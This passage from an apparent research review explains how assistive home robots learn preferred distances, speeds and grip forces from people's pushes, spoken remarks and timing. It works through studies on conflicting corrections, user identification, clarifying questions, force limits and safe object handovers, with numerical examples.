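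A robot that learns slowly can still react quickly. When the woman pushes the arm away, the robot can retreat at once as far as she wants and stay there for the rest of the delivery, while changing its stored distance only a little. It can also change the stored distance in large steps when she asks for more room and in small steps when she asks for less. But accidental pushes away then change the distance more than accidental pushes towards her, so the robot will tend to end up further away than she likes.

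Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found in *FLoRA* that recent methods for adapting a trained robot could fit a small set of new preferences so closely that the robot could no longer do its original task. Their method keeps the original reward model in place and adds a small number of parameters for the new preferences. Like the bound on ĝ, this limits how much a few corrections can change what the robot has learned.

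### Two residents who correct in turn

A robot may never settle on one behaviour, even if every correction is accurate. For example, a man might want the robot to stop 0.6 metres away, while his wife wants 1.2 metres. The robot stores one distance for both of them, and they take turns correcting it. After each correction, the robot changes the stored distance to halfway between its current value and the one that person wants.

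| | Start | He corrects | She corrects | He corrects | She corrects | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in metres | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.80 and 1.00 in turn |

The robot ends up alternating between 0.8 metres after his corrections and 1.0 metre after hers, so it always stops too far away for him and too close for her. Each correction halves the error for the person who made it, and so meets the Lyapunov condition for that person. But the two people have different resting points, and each correction moves the robot away from the other person's. Smaller steps only hide the problem. If each correction removes 10 per cent of the error, the robot alternates between 0.88 and 0.92 metres, which looks like a stable preference, although neither person has it.

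If he corrects the robot three times for each time she does, its distance moves between 0.64 and 0.92 metres. If she never corrects it, the distance converges to 0.6 metres. From a start of 1.2 metres, five of his corrections bring it to 0.62, about half of what she wants. She may not correct the robot because she has dementia, cannot reach the arm or does not want an argument. In each case, the robot's own records would show smooth learning.

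One way to protect people from each other's corrections is to let each person's corrections bring the robot closer to that person but not to anyone else.

### Noise, bias, a change of mind or a conflict

How a robot should respond to a surprising correction depends on its cause. The invented records below show the distances, in metres, that five successive corrections indicated.

| Cause | Corrections | Sensible response |
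|---|---|---|
| Noise: she wants 0.9 and pushes unevenly | 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 1.0 | Average them |
| Bias: she wants 0.9 but always pushes 0.2 too far | 1.0, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 | Measure the bias and subtract it |
| Change of mind: she wanted 0.6 and now wants 1.2 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 1.2, 1.2 | Discard the old ones |
| Conflict: he wants 0.6 and she wants 1.2 | 0.6, 1.2, 0.6, 1.2, 0.6 | Keep them separate |

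A robot can recognise noise because the corrections scatter around a fixed centre, but it cannot recognise a constant bias from the corrections alone. If a biased person's corrections centre on 1.1 metres, an unbiased person who wanted 1.1 metres would produce the same record. Averaging the corrections makes the robot more confident in the wrong distance, so it has to stop at 1.1 metres and ask whether that is right.

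Only some biases in a person's corrections leave a lasting error. Someone who always pushes 50% farther than she intends will still stop pushing once the distance is right, as long as the robot doesn't adjust too much after each push. But a constant pull in one direction, such as drawing the cup towards her body each time she lowers it, does leave a lasting error.

People are also biased about when to correct a robot. In the shape-placing experiment of Wang and colleagues, when the robot was usually wrong, participants missed 11.3 per cent of the necessary corrections and made unnecessary ones in 2.0 per cent of the trials that would have succeeded. When the robot was usually right, those rates were 2.8 and 9.8 per cent. The researchers consider missed corrections more harmful because they can teach the robot that a failure was fine, while unnecessary corrections still show it an acceptable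 way to do the task.

A single correction to 1.2 metres could mean that the woman has changed her preference or that she pushed badly, and the robot can distinguish the two only when later corrections agree. In simulation, StROL coped when people switched goals after two of the five timesteps, but the new goal was always one that its training had covered. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* keeps an explicit memory of preferences, so it can replace an outdated entry instead of averaging it with the new one.

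A robot can detect conflict as two clusters only if it keeps the individual corrections, which the Kalman filter does not do. The filter's uncertainty depends on how many corrections it has had and in what situations, and hardly at all on whether they agree. With M at zero, its uncertainty about the 0.9-metre estimate would steadily shrink as the couple took turns correcting the robot. Even a robot that detected the two clusters could not tell whether they came from a couple or from one woman who wants more room on days when her shoulder hurts. It would need a record of who made each correction and in what circumstances.

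Researchers are looking for extra evidence that could separate such cases. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which deals with language models, shows mathematically that response times can reveal preferences that choices leave ambiguous. In a home, a slow response might instead be due to stiff joints. The text-based agents in *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treat a correction as a hypothesis until observations support or contradict it, or they have actively checked it. This suits a factual claim such as "the cup is empty", but no observation can contradict "I want more room", so the robot has to accept that correction for now and ask later whether it should last.

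Robots can also learn from less precise feedback. Wang treated corrections only as comparisons, and the values learned this way also worked for participants whose data were not used in training. If people dislike "too near" and "too far" equally, the corrected behaviour is better than the original as long as the correction moves the robot by less than twice the original error, the same limit as in the Lyapunov condition. In Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Improving through Interaction*, people rank several robot behaviours that differ enough to tell apart. The method was robust to noisy and inconsistent rankings, and non-expert users preferred it to the alternatives.

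### Separate profiles and mistaken identity

If the robot keeps a separate profile for each resident, the alternation stops. His distance converges to 0.6 metres and hers to 1.2. If she never corrects the robot, her profile keeps its default distance. His corrections don't change that default, but she will be comfortable only if it is large enough.

Profiles work only if the robot can identify the user. *CarryOn* (2026) gave a real robot arm a profile for each user, which it could revise when a preference changed, and its recorded failures included misidentification. In *AFA* (2026), a dialogue system for communal living, most of the difficulty of serving several people came from identifying the speaker, not from how detailed the profiles were. The system identified speakers perfectly, but only with synthetic voices. *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying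 Observation Conditions* (2026) points out that people change their clothes and posture, and that household noise masks their speech. A push may be even harder to attribute, because a force on the arm gives the robot no face or voice to recognize.

A coffee-serving robot recognised returning customers on only 16 of 40 visits during a 12-day trial in a university building. Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCafé in the Open*, avoided face recognition for privacy reasons and relied on the email address that customers typed. One regular typed different gibberish each time, so the robot split that person's history across unrelated records. Almost half of all orders involved groups, in which the robot could not tell who was speaking. A household has far fewer people to tell apart, but it also has visitors, carers and conversations across the room.

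Mistaking one person for another is more dangerous than failing to recognise someone. If the robot fails to recognise the wife, it uses its default. If it mistakes her for her husband, it comes within 0.6 metres, and when she pushes it away, it stores her correction in his profile. The robot should therefore need strong evidence before it uses a profile that brings it closer than the default. While it is unsure, it can still back off when asked, but it should not save the change in anyone's profile.

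When both people are in the room, the robot can sometimes satisfy both by tracking its distance from each. If they sit at least 0.6 metres apart, it can stand on the side of him away from her, 0.6 metres from him and at least 1.2 from her. If they share a small sofa, no position satisfies both, and the safer choice is to stay 1.2 metres from her and put his cup on a table he can reach.

That choice could be wrong if he has to lean so far that he might fall. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* proposes weighing people's reasons together with what the robot observes. Each option starts with a strength τ between 0 and 1, the same for every option. The robot adds up the strengths of the reasons for an option, subtracts those against it to get E, and, if E is positive, calculates the option's final strength:

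σ = τ + (1 − τ)·E² / (1 + E²)

Suppose both distances start with a score of 0.5. The arm frightens her, and this reason, with a strength of 0.8, raises the score for 1.2 metres to 0.70. He cannot reach, and this reason, with a strength of 0.6, raises the score for 0.6 metres to 0.63, so the robot stays 1.2 metres away. If it then sees him leaning dangerously and gives that observation a strength of 0.5, the score for 0.6 metres rises to 0.77 and the robot moves in to that distance. If the scores tie, the robot can ask them.

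The calculation makes the decision easy to inspect, and the robot does not need retraining when circumstances change. But someone has to set the strengths, and a small change in them can reverse the decision. The researchers illustrated the method with a caregiver and an older person who disagreed about repeating a frailty test. The older person's reason was that she did not feel safe. A resident who cannot explain her reasons would contribute nothing to the sum, so the robot's minimum distance from her should not be among the options the calculation chooses between.

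## Using words and timing to interpret a correction

A few spoken words can show which feature a push was meant to change. If the woman in the armchair says "keep it lower" as she pushes the robot's arm down and slightly towards herself, the robot has no reason to infer that she also wants the cup closer. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, built a learner that combines a push with a remark made at the same time.

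### Merging a push with a remark

The robot first works out how the push changed each feature (ΔΦ), just as it would if it learned from pushes alone. Speech recognition software transcribes the remark, and a language model processes it twice. The first time, the model marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the remark. The second time, it estimates how much each feature's weight should change (μ) and rates its confidence in that estimate from 0 to 1. Both prompts list the feature changes from the push, and the second also gives the current weights.

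The robot then updates each weight i:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + (σᵢ²·ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ·σᵢ² + 1)

Here σ² is the uncertainty of the language model's estimate, which is close to zero at high confidence and very large at low confidence. Λ sets how strongly the update favors the old weight, and is a million times larger for irrelevant features than for relevant ones. The result is the most probable weight given the push, the remark and the old weight.

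The table below uses the earlier example, in which a downward push changes the features for staying low and staying clear by +0.4 and −0.1, and their weights start at 0 and 0.5. Suppose the language model marks only height as relevant and suggests raising its weight by 1.0.

| Confidence in the estimate | New weight on staying low | New weight on staying clear |
|---|---|---|
| No remark, push only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
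| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

When the robot has low confidence in its interpretation of the remark, it learns almost entirely from the push, but only about height. At high confidence, the remark changes the weight about two and a half times as much as the push alone would have, so confidently misreading a remark does more harm than a clumsy push.

If the language model marks a feature as irrelevant but gives a confidence of exactly 1 for changing it, σ² is zero and the suggested change still takes full effect. Engineers could prevent this by capping the confidence at 0.95.

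Abi Nader and colleagues cap the suggested change at five times the feature change from the push. This keeps the learning stable, but also means a remark cannot change the weight of a feature that the push did not change. A person who says "keep it lower" without touching the arm would teach the robot nothing. The researchers leave speech-only corrections to future work, so the method does not yet help people who cannot push.

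### Why words alone did as well in simulation

The first test used a simulated arm that had to carry an object past an obstacle. Each push away from the obstacle also moved the object further from its goal, so a robot that learned from pushes alone could not tell which change the person wanted. The researchers scaled the learned weights so that only their relative sizes counted, then measured their squared error.

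| What the robot learned from | Weight error |
|---|---|
| Pushes alone | 0.1018 |
| Pushes, with the remark only selecting the features | 0.1000 |
| Pushes and remarks combined | 0.0444 |
| Remarks alone, with the push described in the prompt | 0.0427 |

The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. Remarks alone did so well because the language model's prompt still described what the push had done to each feature, and because the simulated person's remarks closely matched the robot's features. Adding the push to the formula as well gave the robot little new information. When the researchers removed the description from the prompt, the error rose because the model could not identify what a vague remark such as "Careful!" referred to.

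The second row shows that selecting the right features hardly helped in this task. Most of the improvement came from the language model's estimate of how much to change the weights, which is harder for a person to check than a list of features.

A driving simulation tested vaguer remarks. With pushes alone, the average error was 0.51. Adding "Be careful" reduced it to 0.28, and "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17. Adding remarks to the pushes cut the error by 70 and 87 per cent in the two scenes without other cars, but by only 23 and 35 per cent in the two scenes with them.

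In a pilot study with real people, 12 expert users corrected a simulated arm with a hand controller while explaining their corrections aloud, and both methods that used language did better than pushes alone. Then 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel. This time the combined method had significantly lower error than steering or language alone, and participants preferred it. Their instructions were messier than those of the simulated users. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any of the car's features, so the robot had to rely more on their steering.

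One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the remark kept the car from learning the wrong behaviour. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", but the language model interpreted the word correctly because there was a cone in the scene. These cases are encouraging, but the researchers did not test contradictory corrections systematically. Participants did not find the combined method significantly easier or more predictable, and nobody tried it with a physical arm.

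Speech is also slow. In these studies, recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second covers 0.7 to 1.5 metres in that time. Abi Nader and colleagues expect to cut the delay to under a second, but a home robot should still yield to the push immediately and use the words afterwards to decide what to learn.

### "Stay away" from what?

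People often leave an important part out of a command, such as the object ("stay away") or the relation ("table"). *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) interprets such commands using a demonstration, in which the person guides the robot's arm through the task by hand. A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrites the command to explain the difference. If the demonstrated path bends around a laptop, "stay away" becomes "stay away from the laptop".

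The robot describes each moment of the task with 19 numbers, including the positions of its gripper, the laptop and the person. The language model marks the numbers that matter for the rewritten command. During training, the system adds random noise to each of the other numbers in turn and penalises any change in the reward:

penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ)·|r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

The mark mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it does not, s is the original situation, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same situation with noise added to number j. The robot learns to ignore irrelevant details instead of treating them as the reason for a path. It also needed far fewer demonstrations than a method that used the command without the marks. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked less well, because a wrong mark then removed useful information completely.

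The rewritten commands included the right meaning in 76.4 per cent of cases. Newer language models may do better than the GPT-5 used here, but the test was fairly simple, with six preferences that each concerned a single object. The model produced an average of only 1.12 versions of each command, so a person would rarely have had alternatives to choose from.

Rewriting the commands raised the share of marked numbers that were important from 53 to 71 per cent, but slightly lowered the share of important numbers that the model marked, from 91 to 88 per cent. The second figure matters more for safety, because if the model fails to mark the person's position, the training teaches the robot to give a path the same reward however close it passes to her.

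The researchers tested vague commands only in simulation, and trained the robot on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting. They also tested clear commands with a real arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. In the real-arm tests, the robot's chosen paths lost 45 per cent less reward than those of the method without marks. The experiments do not show how well the robot would cope with a vague command from someone at home. The comparison with the shortest path also cannot separate the laptop from the person if the two are always side by side.

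### What the moment of a push reveals

To use the timing of corrections as evidence, Wang tested two hypotheses about how a person's opinion of the robot's movement changes before she steps in. The first is that her opinion declines steadily. The second is that it rises while the robot seems to be making progress, then drops.

The 876 corrections came from the shape-placing experiment of Wang and colleagues, in which 120 people supervised a real robot arm. The participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths. The researchers kept only corrections that began in the first 90 per cent of a movement, so that there was enough to analyse before and after each correction.

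The program turns each correction into pairs of moments, one of which should score higher than the other. Under the steady-decline hypothesis, every moment before the intervention scores higher than the next one. Under the peak-and-drop hypothesis, scores rise until the peak and then fall. Nobody can observe the peak, so the program alternates between estimating when it occurred and updating the scores. It can also learn from the correction itself by comparing the corrected path with the rest of the planned path, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. A small neural network learns scores that fit these comparisons, using features such as how directly the arm is heading for its goal.

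The robot then used the learned scores to predict where the person wanted the shape to go and how many seconds remained before she would intervene. The first column below measures how far the robot's probabilities for the goal were from the correct ones. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| What the program learned from | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the correction |
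|---|---|---|
| Corrected path, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Corrected path as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop before the correction | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The steady decline in scores before people stepped in best predicted when they would do so, and their actions afterward best predicted their goal. A program that combined the two did well at both predictions, but not significantly better than the best single method for either. Shuffling the scores made most of the forecasts worse, so the pattern over time carried information.

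The steady-decline hypothesis may suit this task better than it suits fetching things in a home. An arm heading for the wrong hole looks worse the further it goes, but a robot bringing a cup of tea may move acceptably until the last half metre.

The forecasts are also less useful than they appear, because the program was given the correct goal and tested only on movements that people had corrected. A home robot would not be told the goal or whether a correction was coming. Even an error of 0.94 seconds amounts to about 23 centimetres of travel at 0.25 metres per second. No robot has yet used these scores to choose its movements.

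In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that timing helped a program infer the goal at the moment a person took hold of the arm. Timing added nothing once she had let go, because people usually released the arm close to the goal. When the analysis included the corrections that came latest in the arm's movement, timing didn't help even at first touch. Many participants waited to correct the arm until it had almost finished moving, and in a home the tea could already be near someone's face by then.

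Slow reactions can also mislead the robot. Suppose the arm crosses in front of the woman's face, which she dislikes, and then moves to her right, which she likes. If she takes two seconds to reach the arm, it will have moved half a metre by then. Under the steady-decline hypothesis, the robot would conclude that its final position was the worst part of the movement and learn to avoid her right side. The participants came from a university community, so the results do not show how well the method works for people with slow or variable reactions. A home robot would need to measure each person's usual delay and rely less on timing when that delay varies.

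### Rules from a few minutes of speech

A robot can also learn from what people say before it starts working near them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis to watch videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen. The participants then said or typed what they thought of it, in responses of 4 to 226 words.

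A language model first uses a framework from occupational therapy to identify the physical or psychological need behind each remark. It then writes a default setting, any exceptions and the reason for them. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when it approaches from the side, because that approach makes the user feel unsafe. The model converts these statements into decision trees. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that leads to a low, medium or high setting for the robot's speed, its distance or how often it announces what it is doing.

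Giving spoken feedback this way took about six minutes. Comparing pairs of settings would have required 153 choices, and participants completed only about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. A questionnaire took about four minutes, but participants found speech less mentally and physically demanding.

The system generates ten sets of rules, and a second language model selects the one with the fewest structural errors. If none is perfect, a person reviews them. But the second model checks only whether the rules are well formed and is instructed to ignore the clinical reasoning, so it could give a perfect score to a rule that makes the robot fast for someone who asked for it to be slow.

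In the study, people provided the missing check. Two experts traced all 42 of the language model's conclusions into the decision trees and found no errors. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and consistent with what the participants had said, and the participants largely approved of them. This is good evidence that the system can write sensible rules, but nobody ran the rules on a robot. A household would also need someone to review the rules as the therapists did.

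Because the system works offline, its rules stay the same from day to day, and a carer can read them before the robot uses them. But the rules cannot adapt as someone gets used to the robot or her condition changes. Shankar and colleagues propose adding brief updates later, which would need the same checks.

### Working out a vague request

Sometimes the robot has to work out what help a person wants before it can learn how she wants it done. In *PARAssist*, Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) studied requests such as "help me with the laundry". Their system observes which tasks a person does alone and which she gives to the robot. A vision-language model rates the demands of each task, such as reaching overhead, bending down or lifting. A simple statistical model then uses these ratings to learn which kinds of task she tends to hand over.

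When she makes a vague request, the system lists possible tasks and multiplies two scores for each: how relevant the task is to what she has been doing, and how likely she is to want help with it. Suppose starting the washing machine scores 0.9 for relevance but only 0.2 for preference, because she always presses the buttons herself, while picking up a sock scores 0.6 and 0.8. The sock has the higher product, 0.48 compared with 0.18, so the robot asks whether she would like it picked up and acts only after she has chosen.

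The researchers tested three laundry scenarios on video, with ten trials each. At least one of the top two suggestions was useful and matched the person's pattern in 29 of the 30 trials. When they removed the preference score, both suggestions failed to match the pattern in 7 of 10 trials in one scenario and 6 of 10 in another. Generating suggestions took about a minute. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds but succeeded in only 25 of the 30 trials.

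Aliasghari and Nejat also ran the system on a real robot at a university reception desk, with members of their research group playing every role. They have not yet tested it with independent users. A person's requests may also differ from her needs. A woman recovering from a shoulder injury might ask the robot to get everything from high shelves even though her physiotherapist wants her to keep reaching.

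### Fluent mistakes and remarks that reach too far

The evidence for these methods comes from quite different kinds of test.

| Work | People involved | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Abi Nader and colleagues | 12 experts and 15 non-experts | Simulated arm and simulated car learned during the session |
| Hwang and colleagues | 2 experts | Simulated and real arms, but vague commands only in simulation |
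| Wang | 120 people | Real arm followed fixed paths; learning took place afterwards |
| Shankar and colleagues | 10 adults with paralysis and 3 therapists | Real robot on video; nobody ran the learned rules |
| Aliasghari and Nejat | Research group members | Video trials and a real robot at a reception desk |

None of these tests had a physical robot change how it moved near a frail person in response to what that person had just said, so they don't show how often a misunderstanding would lead to an unsafe movement.

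A language model's explanation of a correction can be plausible but wrong. If the woman says "keep it down" because the robot's motor is noisy, the model may infer that she wants the cup lower. The cup's path might even support that interpretation if her hand had pushed the arm down a little. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the model's confidence reflects how often it is right, but acknowledge that ensuring this is an open problem. A home robot should say what it will do differently, such as "I'll carry cups lower from now on", so that the woman can object before it stores the change.

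A robot can also understand a remark correctly but apply it too widely. "You can come closer" might refer only to the television remote she is trying to reach. If the robot stores it as a general preference, it will also bring the next cup of hot tea closer. Applying "stay further back" too widely is usually less harmful, though it could leave her unable to reach her cup.

The robot can therefore apply a request for more room or less speed broadly at first. It should apply permission to come closer or move faster only to the same object and situation until the person confirms that she meant it more broadly. The decision trees of Shankar and colleagues make this easier because anyone can read them to see where a rule applies.

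Methods that rely on speech work less well for people who cannot speak clearly. Shankar and colleagues' system handled small transcription errors caused by mild speech impairments, but everyone in their study could speak or type. Other people communicate through switches, eye movements or picture boards, which may allow only a few words. If a robot treats long spoken explanations as stronger evidence than a single press of a switch, it will adapt better to people who can talk easily.

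### When to ask instead of updating

Research on clarifying questions has gradually moved from whether a robot can ask to what it should ask and when, as *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes. One answer to the last question is to ask when the robot's uncertainty is greater than the cost of interrupting. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) measures that uncertainty as entropy:

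H = −Σ p·log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible goal. In the earlier example with three wrong objectives, the robot assigned them probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent after one path, an entropy of 1.4 bits. After three paths the probabilities were 93, 3 and 3 per cent, or about 0.4 bits. If the penalty for an interruption is 1 bit, the robot asks after the first path but not after the third, although all three objectives are still wrong. So it also needs to ask when its situational confidence is low.

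Whether a robot should ask a question also depends on how serious a mistake would be. *PACT* (2026) scores robots by dividing the share of steps at which they help correctly by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.70. One that asks at every step and is right 95 per cent of the time scores 0.48, while one that asks at every fifth step and is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.75. The score sensibly discourages constant questions about socks and shirts, but it treats a misplaced shirt and spilled tea as equally serious, so a robot carrying something hot should be readier to ask.

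When a person makes a factual remark, a robot may need to check its surroundings instead of asking a question, a choice that *Knowing When to Yield* builds into its agents. For example, a robot told that the cup is empty could weigh the cup before speeding up.

A robot can choose what to ask about by looking at how much a feature varies between demonstrations. Merker and colleagues reason that people keep a feature fairly constant when they are paying attention to it. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and in both cases the robot has a reason to ask. The method could fail in a home where little moves. If the laptop and the chair never move, the cup's distance from the laptop may stay constant even though nobody has thought about it, and the robot would not ask.

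The question also has to be easy to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that a question can separate the possibilities efficiently and still be hard for a person to answer, and that wrong or uncertain answers lead to more questions. "Should I stay further from you, or from the laptop?" is easier to answer than a question about centimetres. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) instructs a language model to write one short, polite question that presents the available options. A home robot should add "or something else", since the right answer may be missing from its list.

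If avoiding the laptop and avoiding the woman lead to the same wide path, the robot can take that path, deliver the tea and then ask which explanation is right before storing either. If one interpretation would bring the cup closer to her, the robot should stop and ask first. Someone who cannot speak could answer with a switch, a nod or a look towards one of two lights, taking as much time as they need. If the robot gets no answer, it should keep its distance for that delivery and leave its weights unchanged.

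## Handovers, feeding and contact force

A robot that is unsure what someone wants can often keep its distance and ask. It can't do that while helping them out of a chair, putting a cup in their hand or lifting a spoon to their mouth. In these tasks it also has to apply the right amount of force, and the person may feel a mistake before they can correct it.

### A force limit people can read

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a humanoid robot to yield along its whole upper body when someone pushes or pulls it. Their design starts from six points on the robot: its shoulders, elbows and hands. As in ordinary impedance control, a virtual spring and damper pull each point towards its planned position:

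f = K(x* − x) + D(v* − v)

Here x and v are the point's position and velocity, x* and v* are the planned ones, K is the stiffness of the spring and D is the damping. Lu and colleagues scale this force down whenever it exceeds a limit τ:

f ← f · min(1, τ / ‖f‖)

For example, if the spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and someone holds the arm 20 centimetres from its planned position, the spring would pull with 40 newtons without a force limit. With a limit of 10 newtons, the force stays at 10.

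The springs exist only in a model used during training. On the real robot, the joints are moved by a neural network that learned in simulation to imitate the model's movement. In some simulated contacts the robot presses against something, and in others an outside force pulls its arms towards a posture taken from recordings of human movement. Using whole postures keeps the forces on the shoulder, elbow and hand consistent with one another. During training, the force limit given to the network changes every five seconds to a value between 5 and 15 newtons, so the network learns to be softer or firmer on request.

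The researchers then pushed the real robot's wrist with a hand-held force gauge. With the new method's limit set to 10 newtons, the arm yielded at about 10 newtons in every posture they tried. It yielded only at 24.6 newtons under a network trained without outside forces, and at 51.1 newtons under one trained to keep moving while forces of up to 30 newtons acted on the robot's hands. With that last network, the robot had learned to withstand pushes by becoming stiffer, and pushing its arm tended to shift its torso and upset its balance. In another test, the robot hugged a mannequin deliberately placed out of position. The forces stayed bounded with the new method, but with the other two networks the robot pressed harder and less predictably or could not complete the hug.

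A setting like this is easier to keep safe than a preference stored in network weights. A carer can read it and check it with a gauge, and software can record every change and restore an earlier value. Undoing a change to the network might also undo other things the robot has learned. According to Nguyen and colleagues, researchers increasingly put changes made after deployment into small, reversible modules and leave the main network unchanged. A home robot could do the same with force by learning one number for each person and task.

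But the network has only been trained to follow the force limit, and nothing guarantees that it will. The real robot sometimes exceeded its limit by 1 to 3 newtons, which is up to 60 per cent over a 5-newton limit. The network was also never trained with limits below 5 newtons, so setting the limit to 2 might not make the robot any gentler. A hard limit therefore needs a separate mechanism to enforce it, such as a safety filter.

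The number is also easy to misread because it applies to each of the six points separately. Two hands and two elbows at 10 newtons each could press on a person with 40 newtons in total. The number also limits force, but skin damage depends partly on pressure. Lu and colleagues calculate that 15 newtons spread over 16 square centimetres, a realistic area for a hug, gives about 9 kilopascals, which is within the range that rehabilitation researchers recommend for comfort. On a quarter of a square centimetre, the same force gives 64 times the pressure. That is still below the levels at which an industrial standard expects pain in the back or chest, but those levels don't cover a hard edge pressing on the thin skin of an old woman's wrist.

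### How hard to hold a cup

When a robot hands someone a cup, too weak a grip drops it, while too strong a grip crushes it or keeps it from her. If two fingers hold the cup from the sides, friction has to carry the weight, so each finger must press with at least

F = W / 2μ

where W is the weight the robot is carrying and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. As the person takes some of the weight, the force the robot needs falls. People adjust their grip accordingly. *Object Handovers*, a review of the field, reports that grip force rises and falls in a straight line with load, except when one person is carrying very little of it. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, describe a robot controller based on the same relationship:

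F_grip = k·F_load + F₀

The slope k depends on the object's weight, shape and material, and F₀ is a safety margin. In the invented example below, the cup weighs 4 newtons, k is 1.5 and F₀ is 1 newton. The coefficient of friction is 0.5 when the cup is dry and 0.25 when it is wet.

| Weight on the robot | Robot's grip | Grip needed, dry cup | Grip needed, wet cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 N | 7 N | 4 N | 8 N |
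| 2 N | 4 N | 2 N | 4 N |
| 0.5 N | 1.75 N | 0.5 N | 1 N |

The dry cup is safe throughout, but the wet one slips before the woman has touched it. Raising k to 2.5 would give a grip of 11 newtons at full load, which would hold the wet cup but might crush a paper one. A robot can weigh the cup with a wrist sensor, but it has to estimate the friction or notice the cup starting to slip.

The rule also depends on how the person takes the cup. When she lifts it, the load on the robot falls and the fingers relax. But a robot that measures only the vertical load keeps holding on if she pulls the cup straight towards her, because the robot still carries the weight. Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023), in *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers*, used the forces and torques in every direction. They recorded 13 pairs of people passing a baton fitted with sensors, and trained a neural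 network on 11 of the pairs to predict how the giver's grip would change over the next 0.6 seconds. For the other two pairs, the predicted grip was close to the real one and reached zero at the same time. The network had not yet controlled a robot's hand. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a similar network chose when a robot should start to let go, and 95 per cent of participants ranked its handovers the most natural.

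### When to let go

According to *Object Handovers* (2020), when one person hands an object to another, the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing. Many robots leave the timing to the receiver simply by opening the gripper once she pulls hard enough.

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, tested this rule with 68 people who had never handled the robot before. The robot let go when the pull reached 3 newtons. Some people pulled the object out within three seconds, while others began cautiously and pulled harder when nothing happened. A third group held the object without pulling, and some of them told the robot to release it, but the robot did not respond to speech. Each person took eight objects, and 48 people changed their approach along the way, including 27 who switched between pulling and not pulling.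 The researchers conclude that a robot should fit its release to the person and keep adjusting it.

A fixed threshold doesn't suit every object either. In *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023), people pulled harder on a heavier baton, but with less force relative to its weight. A threshold in newtons that suits a full mug may therefore be too high for a spoon, and a threshold set as a fraction of the object's weight would also need adjusting.

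In the 68-person study, the robot opened its gripper ten seconds after asking the person to take the object if they had not pulled hard enough by then. This was safe because the gripper's wide base kept the object from falling. With an ordinary gripper, a robot using the same timer could drop hot tea into the lap of someone who had only rested a hand on the cup.

A robot can tell a deliberate pull from a knock more reliably if it takes into account how long the force lasts. Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, trained a humanoid to hand over a box using recordings of 400 handovers in which an operator controlled the robot. Its network receives a summary of the forces on the fingertips over the last 0.9 seconds, and its arms yield to a pull while it determines whether to let go. In a test on recordings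 that included shakes and taps, a network that received only the current force crossed the threshold for opening the hands 51 times in ten handovers, compared with three times for the network that received the force history.

Ten new participants then tried three versions of the robot. In half the trials, the robot was supposed to let go. In the other half, it was supposed to hold on while the participant tapped the box, pulled it briefly or pushed it the wrong way.

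| | Force history and yielding arms | Yielding arms only | Force history only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing | 93% | 54% | 82% |
| Median delay before release | 1.70 s | 2.35 s | 2.00 s |
| Peak pull needed | 4.07 N | 4.67 N | 4.74 N |

Without touch sensing, the robot could mistake the movement of its own yielding arms for the person taking the box, and it correctly held on in only 10 per cent of trials in which people gripped the box without pulling. Without yielding arms, the robot sometimes dropped the box because people pulled it free before the robot's hands had finished opening. All ten participants rated the full version the safest.

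In one trial, two brief tugs reached the same peak of 3.8 newtons as the final pull. The robot held on through the tugs, which lasted about 0.2 seconds each, and let go after about 1.5 seconds of steady pulling. Waiting for a steady pull protects a person who bumps the box, but someone with a tremor might produce only brief tugs, and someone with weak hands might be unable to keep pulling that long. Part of the delay came from training, in which the operator waited about a second after the participant announced the pull. Marra and colleagues leave release strategies for different users to future work.

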